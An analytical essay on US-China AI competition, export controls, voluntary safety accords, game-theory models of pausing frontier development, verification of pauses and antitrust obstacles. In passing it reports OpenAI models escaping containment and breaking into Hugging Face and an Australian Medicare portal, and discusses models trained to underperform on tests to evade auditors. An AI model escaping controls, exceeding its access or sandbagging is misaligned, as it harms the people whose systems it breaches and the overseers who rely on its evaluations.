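National security adds to the pressure that shareholders and customers put on AI companies to hurry. In Davos, Amodei talked about geopolitical adversaries when he explained why Anthropic couldn't just slow down. An investor who wants growth and a general who fears China may ask a company for the same thing, and each makes the other's request harder to refuse. But security and commercial interests don't always agree. The US government has also punished an AI company, taken its products off the market and let Nvidia sell chips to its Chinese rivals.

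### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz gave the security dilemma its name in a 1950 paper, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. A state that feels threatened arms itself. Its neighbors can't be sure the weapons are only for defense, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer. This can happen even if none of them wants a war.

Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Even peaceful states then have reason to fear each other. They can relax if either condition is absent. A fortress, for example, protects its owner but can't be used to invade anyone.

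AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and might enter a crisis each expecting to win. Specialists also disagree about whether AI will favor attackers.

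An invented example shows how a defensive step can start a race. Suppose Beijing will hold back only if it is at least 60 percent sure that Washington wants safety rather than domination, and it starts out 70 percent sure. Washington then bans the sale of advanced chips to China. Beijing thinks a government that wanted only safety would do this half the time, and one that wanted domination would do it 90 percent of the time. Its confidence falls to

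(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 56 percent,

so it begins to race. Washington sees China racing and concludes that the ban was wise.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. American lawmakers later proposed that exported chips carry a tracking function to prevent smuggling. In July 2025, China's internet regulator cited that proposal when it summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 had back doors. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which also helped China's own chipmakers.

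### China as an argument against rules

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan, asking for relief from state AI laws and a secure right to train models on copyrighted material. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use such data and American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Authors and newspapers were then suing OpenAI over that kind of copying, so the policy it recommended for beating China would also have helped it in court.

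Rendall and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. On November 19, 2026, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Companies that favor regulation also invoke China. In Anthropic's June essay on policy, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. He called American export controls a major reason for the US lead and asked Congress to tighten them. He also proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and deny them to adversaries. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but a Chinese official could easily read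 the proposal as a plan for American domination.

Chinese analysts suspect a commercial motive as well. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats Anthropic's warnings as part of a strategy to strengthen its brand before it goes public, and notes that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, similarly accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals.

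### The government as customer and protector

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is about 1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The government matters more to these companies for its influence over how quickly they can build data centers, whether states can regulate them and which chips their Chinese rivals can buy. Its intelligence agencies can also help them protect their models from spies.

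A dispute with the government can hurt an AI developer's business, as Anthropic found. Its model Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, on the condition that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When the contract came up for renewal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove those two restrictions, and the company refused. On February 27, 2026, the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Fudan University, the government had previously reserved that label for foreign competitors.

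Anthropic sued, saying the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks.

The courts have disagreed about the case. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

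The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast Anthropic developed it. But a company that stops improving a model the military depends on is also using its power over that model, and officials might call that a security risk too. That possibility gives executives another reason not to pause alone. They shouldn't exaggerate it, though, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the quarter after the designation.

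### Paying for a slowdown with export controls

Chip controls could give American companies time to slow down. Suppose a shortage of chips holds China's progress to 80 percent of the American pace. If American companies keep going at full speed, their lead grows by 2.4 months every year. They could instead slow to 80 percent of that speed, spend 15 months on work that would have taken 12, and keep the same lead.

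Export controls don't determine whether American companies use the extra time they gain for safety or for better models. A company has no reason to spend that time on safety if its American rivals won't. For the controls to slow development, the government would also have to limit how fast American companies go. Amodei wants both policies, but the Trump administration has rejected the limit and repeatedly changed its mind about the controls.

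In April 2025, the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to sales of a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, for 25 percent. Rendall and colleagues cite this loosening as a sign that the government isn't consistently trying to win a race. The revenue shares also gave the US Treasury a financial interest in chip sales to the country's supposed rival.

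Nvidia and its customers have different interests in chip sales to China. Nvidia earns money from these sales and argues that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic would rather its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Each company presents its commercial interest as the national interest, but they can't both be right about what the export controls should be.

By November 2026, the United States had imposed new curbs on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The chip dispute was still unresolved when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

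### From many companies to two governments

A government, unlike a company, can make all the companies in its territory slow down at once. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a prize of 100, a government could make each firm pause, regardless of what its rival did, by imposing a penalty of more than 31.5 for racing. If the American and Chinese governments both controlled their own companies this way, an agreement to slow down would need two signatures instead of a dozen.

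Fewer racers usually means less danger, but governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. An executive at Google might be disappointed if OpenAI won, while an American general might consider a Chinese victory almost as bad as a catastrophe. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the level of safety the teams choose. Replacing five companies with two governments divides the number of teams by 2.5, so if the governments were more than 2.5 times as hostile to each other as the companies were, they would take greater risks.

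A government that controls its companies can also order them to go faster. A US congressional commission wanted this kind of acceleration when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024.

### What Washington has rewarded and restrained

Since July 2025, the US government has both encouraged speed and occasionally stood in its way:

| Date | Act | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Lighter rules and faster construction |
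| December 2025 | Permission to sell H200 chips to China | More sales for Nvidia and more computing power for Chinese developers |
| February 2026 | Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | A penalty for limiting military use |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary early access for the government |
| June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Nearly three weeks of lost sales |
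| September 25, 2026 | Appeals ruling | The Pentagon's penalty stays in force |
| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits |

None of these acts limited how fast a company could train its next model.

The AI Action Plan, whose full title begins with *Winning the Race*, recommended quicker permits for data centers and less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. But it called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, research into how AI models work and government tests of whether frontier models threaten national security. The plan evidently treated some safety work as a way to help the United States win.

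The executive order of June 2026 took the same approach. It acknowledged that frontier models could endanger national security and set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. It stated explicitly that no license was required.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let the models return on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

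This was the strongest restraint any government had placed on a frontier developer, and it came from an administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI. It shows that officials can act within days, without a new law, when they see a threat to national security. But they used this power on finished models, and by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Companies can't easily coordinate around a rule they aren't allowed to read. If officials can apply the rule to one company and spare its rivals, executives may also become more eager to please the government than to be careful.

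### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to do so too. The signers were Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

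1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work and receives the auditors' reports.

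The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements and has no penalties, though it leaves open turning its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

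Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of these practices. They hadn't always worked. One of OpenAI's models had bypassed a control meant to keep it off the internet before it broke into another company, Hugging Face. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the first break-ins, and that the company's leaders had dismissed them. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, but the public doesn't know whether the warnings reached it.

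An outside auditor with real access could catch some failures of this kind. But under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work, so a company could pass every audit while doubling the speed of its research. On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of AI products that act more independently, including a personal assistant.

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Neither the US nor the Chinese government joined the Paris Call. Its signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines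 or common limit on risk.

The Paris Call is international, so an alert from one country might help another stop an escaped AI. The White House accord includes more of the leading American developers and is more specific about who should check their work. But a company could sign both and keep racing, which makes them easy to sign.

### What China is trying to achieve

China's government has mostly set targets for using AI. In August 2025, its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan called "AI Plus", which covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Getting every factory to use AI depends more on cheap, reliable models than on building the first superintelligence.

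China's leadership may still be interested in AGI. In April 2023, the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to its development and risks. The Chinese term in that statement can also mean general-purpose AI, so it is hard to know how ambitious the Politburo was being. The goal of China's broader AI strategy, published in 2017, is to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Chinese companies are much clearer about their ambitions. Eddie Wu of Alibaba told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal, and later described AGI as only a step toward superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company was pursuing AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

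Chinese companies have fewer resources, however. Alibaba's $53 billion plan covers three years, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast combined spending of ten times as much for 2026 alone. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to the next generation of models. He thought a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. His comments suggest that the chip shortage limits China's research in particular, as advocates of export controls hope.

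Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, examined the idea that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance, and concluded that it was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Wu's speeches are an exception, but they describe one company's ambitions rather than a national program. Still, China's leaders could adopt those ambitions quickly if they came to believe that superintelligence would decide who ruled the world.

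Some people close to China's leadership are worried about the technology itself. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

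The essay doesn't set policy, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leader to slow down. But a party journal is written mainly for Chinese officials, so the essay probably wasn't meant only to delay the Americans. China's economic planning agency also said that month that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, which would bind Chinese companies too.

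### A hotline without a rulebook

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese name uses "AI".

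A hotline between the US and Chinese governments could ease one part of the security dilemma. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government was behind it. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent a war. The United States and the Soviet Union created a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which leaders' messages took hours to arrive.

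On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had begun new AI talks and were still building the channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). Two weeks later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next formal round as due that month.

Agreeing on what to report will be the hard part. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists what China and the United States have yet to settle: a shared definition of a major risk, a list of incidents that each must report, a deadline for reporting them and consequences for a government that stays silent. Without these, a government could decide that an embarrassing accident wasn't serious enough to mention.

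Even friendly governments don't always hear about AI incidents in time. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Washington and Beijing can't use their channel to share news of an incident until companies have told their own governments about it. The channel also doesn't slow AI developers down, but it would help a future agreement by getting officials on both sides used to exchanging bad news.

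### Whether rivalry with China is the reason or the excuse

One explanation for the race among American companies is that China forces it. Chinese developers are only months behind, and an American company that stopped for long would help them catch up. Anthropic's position fits this explanation, because it asks for a common limit on American companies but wants them to speed up again before China passes them.

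Another explanation is that companies and officials want to race anyway, and China gives them a respectable reason. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that if AI was coming regardless, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which came to light in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, didn't mention China. The two men co-founded OpenAI that year. A decade later, OpenAI's closest competitors are still American, and the launches it has reportedly hurried were responses to Google. If every Chinese developer shut down, the remaining companies would still compete for the same customers.

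Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which people with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign threat. A well-known case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force and its supporters predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of falling behind helped justify the buildup, but it can't have been the only cause, because the buildup continued after the fear proved groundless.

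One could make the same comparison for AI. If companies are racing because of China, they should be more willing to slow down when good evidence shows that China has fallen behind, and less willing when it catches up. If they would spend as much in either case, China isn't driving them. So far the evidence is thin. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, one day after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They must have been planning it before R1 showed how close Chinese developers were, although they may already have been worried about China.

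A clearer test would be a binding limit that slowed all American companies equally but left the United States safely ahead. Someone who worried only about China and losing control of AI should accept it. Amodei says he would, and the White House has shown no interest. But someone could refuse in good faith. Huang thinks speed adds no danger, so he has no reason to accept a limit even if it leaves the United States safely ahead. An official might also doubt that the lead is long enough, or that the government would lift the limit in time.

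The best test of officials' motives would be a Chinese offer to slow down on terms that both sides could verify. An American government racing only out of fear of China would have every reason to explore the offer, while one that wanted dominance or worried about the stock market would look for reasons to refuse. Xi has called for cooperation and human control of AI, but he is not known to have made such an offer, and he gives up little by making general statements while China is behind.

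Private minutes and emails from when a company set the date of a training run would also help, because they might show whether its executives were discussing DeepSeek, Google or the next round of fundraising. Altman's email is valuable for that reason, but it is only one message, written before OpenAI existed.

The available evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. Competition among American companies is enough to explain why they rush from one release to the next. Fear of China better explains why the government doesn't stop them, although the government also has economic reasons not to. Even if companies use China as an excuse, it can become a real reason to race. If they keep telling Washington that China is racing for superintelligence, Chinese leaders will hear that the United States is racing for it too, and may decide that they have to join in.

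## Whether a broken pause would be noticed and answered in time

Even without a fine, the two grocers could both stay closed on Sundays if each told the other, "I'll stay closed as long as you do, but if you open, I'll open every Sunday from then on." A grocer who cheats makes $1,200 a week instead of $1,000 until the neighbor notices, and $800 a week after that. The neighbor would notice on the first Sunday, so the cheater would gain $200 once and then make $200 less every week.

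Cheating is more attractive when others take longer to notice it. Suppose the grocers value next week's money 1 percent less than this week's. Cheating is then profitable only if the neighbor takes at least 69 weeks to notice. If they value it 5 percent less, 14 weeks is enough. The threat of retaliation also fails to deter cheating if the cheat can win outright before anyone reacts, as a developer might if a short burst of secret work gave it a decisive advantage.

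### A race that can stop and restart

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. In their earlier model, a firm that stopped could never restart, but here each of two firms can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research moves a threshold forward at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. The firms are safe while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a hazard, the yearly rate of a disaster that would end all their profits. Pacing means moving at speed g, as fast as the threshold.

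A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it races and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and that the hazard beyond it is a constant λ. With a discount rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit makes a firm worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race, and

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace.

If r is 0.15, α − β is 0.10 and g is 0.5, pacing makes each firm worth 10 years of its current profit. Racing makes it worth 20 years of profit if there is no hazard, 10 if the hazard is 0.05 (roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster per year) and 6.7 if it is 0.10. Both firms therefore prefer pacing together once the hazard exceeds 0.05.

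That is their joint preference. What each firm will do by itself depends on two limits that Fudenberg and Koh derive:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because either firm could race alone and do at least as well as if both raced.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing survives. Even against a rival that always races, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while.

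The lower limit in the example is 0.05, the same as the joint preference. The upper limit depends only on α, and is 0.10 if α is 0.20 and 0.50 if α is 1. Between the limits, firms that would both rather pace may still race because each expects the other to. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk has since endorsed Amodei's proposal, but if other developers still agree with Giansiracusa, they have a reason to race.

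If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to give up its lead by slowing down or stopping while the follower races to catch up. The leader will not agree to this if capability is already far beyond the safety threshold, because it would spend too long in danger and without growth while it waited. Pacing is therefore easier to start before capability passes that threshold.

### How the deployment lag rewards cheating

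Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. They then add a deployment lag of L years before a new model becomes visible and starts to earn profits and create risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains L × (1 − g) years of progress on its rival. With a six-month lag and a g of 0.5, the gain is three months. The rival can race once it finds out, but it cannot close the gap because the firm that cheated is also going at full speed.

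For a given hazard, pacing is stable only if the lag is short enough. The table applies the paper's formula to the example for both weak competition (α = 0.2, β = 0.1) and strong competition (α = 1, β = 0.9). A year of progress that the rival doesn't match raises a firm's profits by 22 percent when competition is weak and by 172 percent when it is strong.

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag, weak competition | Longest lag, strong competition |
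|---|---:|---:|
| 0.055 | 12 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.06 | 26 months | 2.6 months |
| 0.08 | 98 months | 7 months |
| 0.10 | any | 12 months |

When competition is strong, firms that hide their models for three months can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.08 but not at 0.06. These numbers come from an invented example, but they show that firms can tolerate much less secrecy when a lead is very profitable.

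The model leaves out two effects of secret work. It assumes that a hidden AI system creates no danger, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test, so a real cheat would run more risk than the one in the model. But a hidden system could also speed up the cheat's research and lengthen its lead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to show their internal progress to outsiders such as METR.

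### Outsiders inside the companies

Amodei also considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By October, six METR employees had equipment and workspace at Anthropic, though the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

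Even extensive access to a company may not be enough to verify a speed limit. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much its research had accelerated, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, but could narrow the speedup only to a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times its old pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether it had kept the promise. A full halt would be easier to check, since any new training run would break it.

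OpenAI has given its evaluators narrower access. In November, it signed agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training that rewards a model for successful behavior. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. These assessments cover how models behave, not how fast research is moving, and a team that sees only one training run can't rule out that another is under way.

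Evaluators who looked at a model only when it was finished would miss even more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behavior behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face arose long before outside tests usually take place. Evaluators also need to be able to displease the company they examine. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and that companies neither own them nor pay them according to what they find. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion.

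### Chips, data centers and reports of training runs

Governments can look for a large training run from outside the company, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could combine satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records and visits to suspicious sites. They could also check the plans of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. No international inspectorate yet has the right to do this for AI. These methods work less well if a developer spreads its training over many small sites.

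Tracking chips has proved difficult even when the US government wanted to stop their sale. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The top of that range, but not the bottom, would be enough for a very large secret cluster.

Some governments ask developers to report their own large training runs. President Biden ordered this in 2023 for runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union requires developers to notify it of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A dishonest developer could leave a secret run out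 of its reports, but it would then break the law as well as its promise to other companies.

The AI Futures Project suggests that during a pause, auditors could check that a company was using all its chips to serve customers. The company might still prepare for the end of the pause. It could build up a stock of training data beforehand, or buy data from a customer that had generated it with the company's own model. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. These preparations would not show up as a training run, but they would help the company restart faster than an honest rival.

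### Better algorithms and secret use

The largest gap in these checks is that counting chips doesn't reveal better algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer that obeyed a fixed limit on computing power would have the equivalent of eight times as much after two years. Better algorithms would also let a developer that broke the pause use a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide.

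Testing the models themselves would catch some of this progress, if inspectors knew which models existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a secret model is harder to monitor than a released one. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether it suddenly improved.

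Employees are more likely to know about a secret model or a better algorithm than satellites are to detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rates protected whistleblowing and confidential interviews with staff as highly feasible within a year. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that states could pay genuine whistleblowers, but concedes that this might look like paying people to betray their countries. AI may make whistleblowers rarer, because fewer people need to know about a secret project if agents write most of the code.

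Several imperfect checks can together deter a developer from secretly breaking a pause. If one method has a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret training run each month, a six-month run has a 26 percent chance of going undetected. Adding a second method that is equally effective and independent of the first lowers that chance to 7 percent. A developer that knows both methods will try to plan around them, so the real chance would be higher.

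### Answering a violation

Developers could respond to a cheat by resuming their own work. They need nobody's permission, but resuming brings back the race they were trying to avoid and may leave the cheat ahead. Resuming is also dangerous if the alarm is false. If inspectors wrongly accused someone in 2 percent of months, the chance of at least one false alarm within two years would be 38 percent. An agreement would last longer if developers resumed only enough work to cancel the suspected gain and then stopped again, rather than racing forever as in the grocers' threat.

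A large enough legal penalty could deter cheating without restarting the race, unless a company expected to become powerful enough to ignore the courts. The penalty of 31.5 from the earlier two-firm example would have to double to 63 if a firm had only a 50 percent chance of being caught. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The European Union can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. These laws punish other failures, such as missing reports, rather than developing AI too fast.

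Governments could also cut off a cheat's supply of chips, since a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. The cheat could keep using the chips it had, but it would fall behind as better ones came out. If its rivals' computing power grew 2.5 times in a year, a cheat that started level with them would end the year with 40 percent as much. That is a serious threat to a company planning a long race, but not to one that needs only three more months. The threat is also weaker against China, because the United States already restricts China's supply.

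### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. A state might start by spying, then spoil training runs with covert cyberattacks, and eventually fire missiles at data centers. If each state knows that the others would sabotage it, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. They want governments to make this deterrent more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centers far from cities.

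Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected to the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has to retaliate only after an attack, which is hard to miss. A state that relies on sabotage has to attack first, based on guesses about what its rival's AI will soon be able to do. Peter Wildeford also doubted that states could see each other's progress clearly enough, or that sabotage would disable a project for long. A developer could spread its work over several sites and keep copies of its models.

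The deployment lag weakens the threat of sabotage, as it weakens the other deterrents. If a decisive advance takes three months and the rival learns of it after four, sabotage would come too late. If governments respond by attacking earlier and on less evidence, they could start a war over a model that was never dangerous. The threat might still deter a leader who thinks an attack is merely possible, and it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other.

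The AI Futures Project would include a similar threat in a treaty. A long pause could leave both countries with huge stocks of chips that they weren't using for research, and progress might be extremely fast if the treaty collapsed. The group therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could gain by leaving the treaty and using those chips for research.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

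American companies may break the law just by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court might put a joint pause in that group, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop better products. A company that pauses alone doesn't violate Section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement.

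Companies that agree to pause may not be able to defend themselves against an antitrust suit by pleading safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to worry about years of lawsuits and triple damages. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that the companies had an agreement.

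On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers claim the companies made an illegal deal when rival executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules.

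Fear of such lawsuits already limits cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, have not discussed how to counter distillation by Chinese companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The article acknowledges that rivalry may also be a reason for their reluctance. Its authors' organization advised on a bill to fix the legal problem.

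U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced that bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. It would let companies agree to delay training, using or releasing AI to reduce certain risks, including loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. They would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned delay. A company that was sued would have to prove it had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. A leading company that also wanted to protect its market share might fail that test.

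Not everyone thinks companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish safety cooperation from collusion. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on what they would allow, but customers and states could still sue. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

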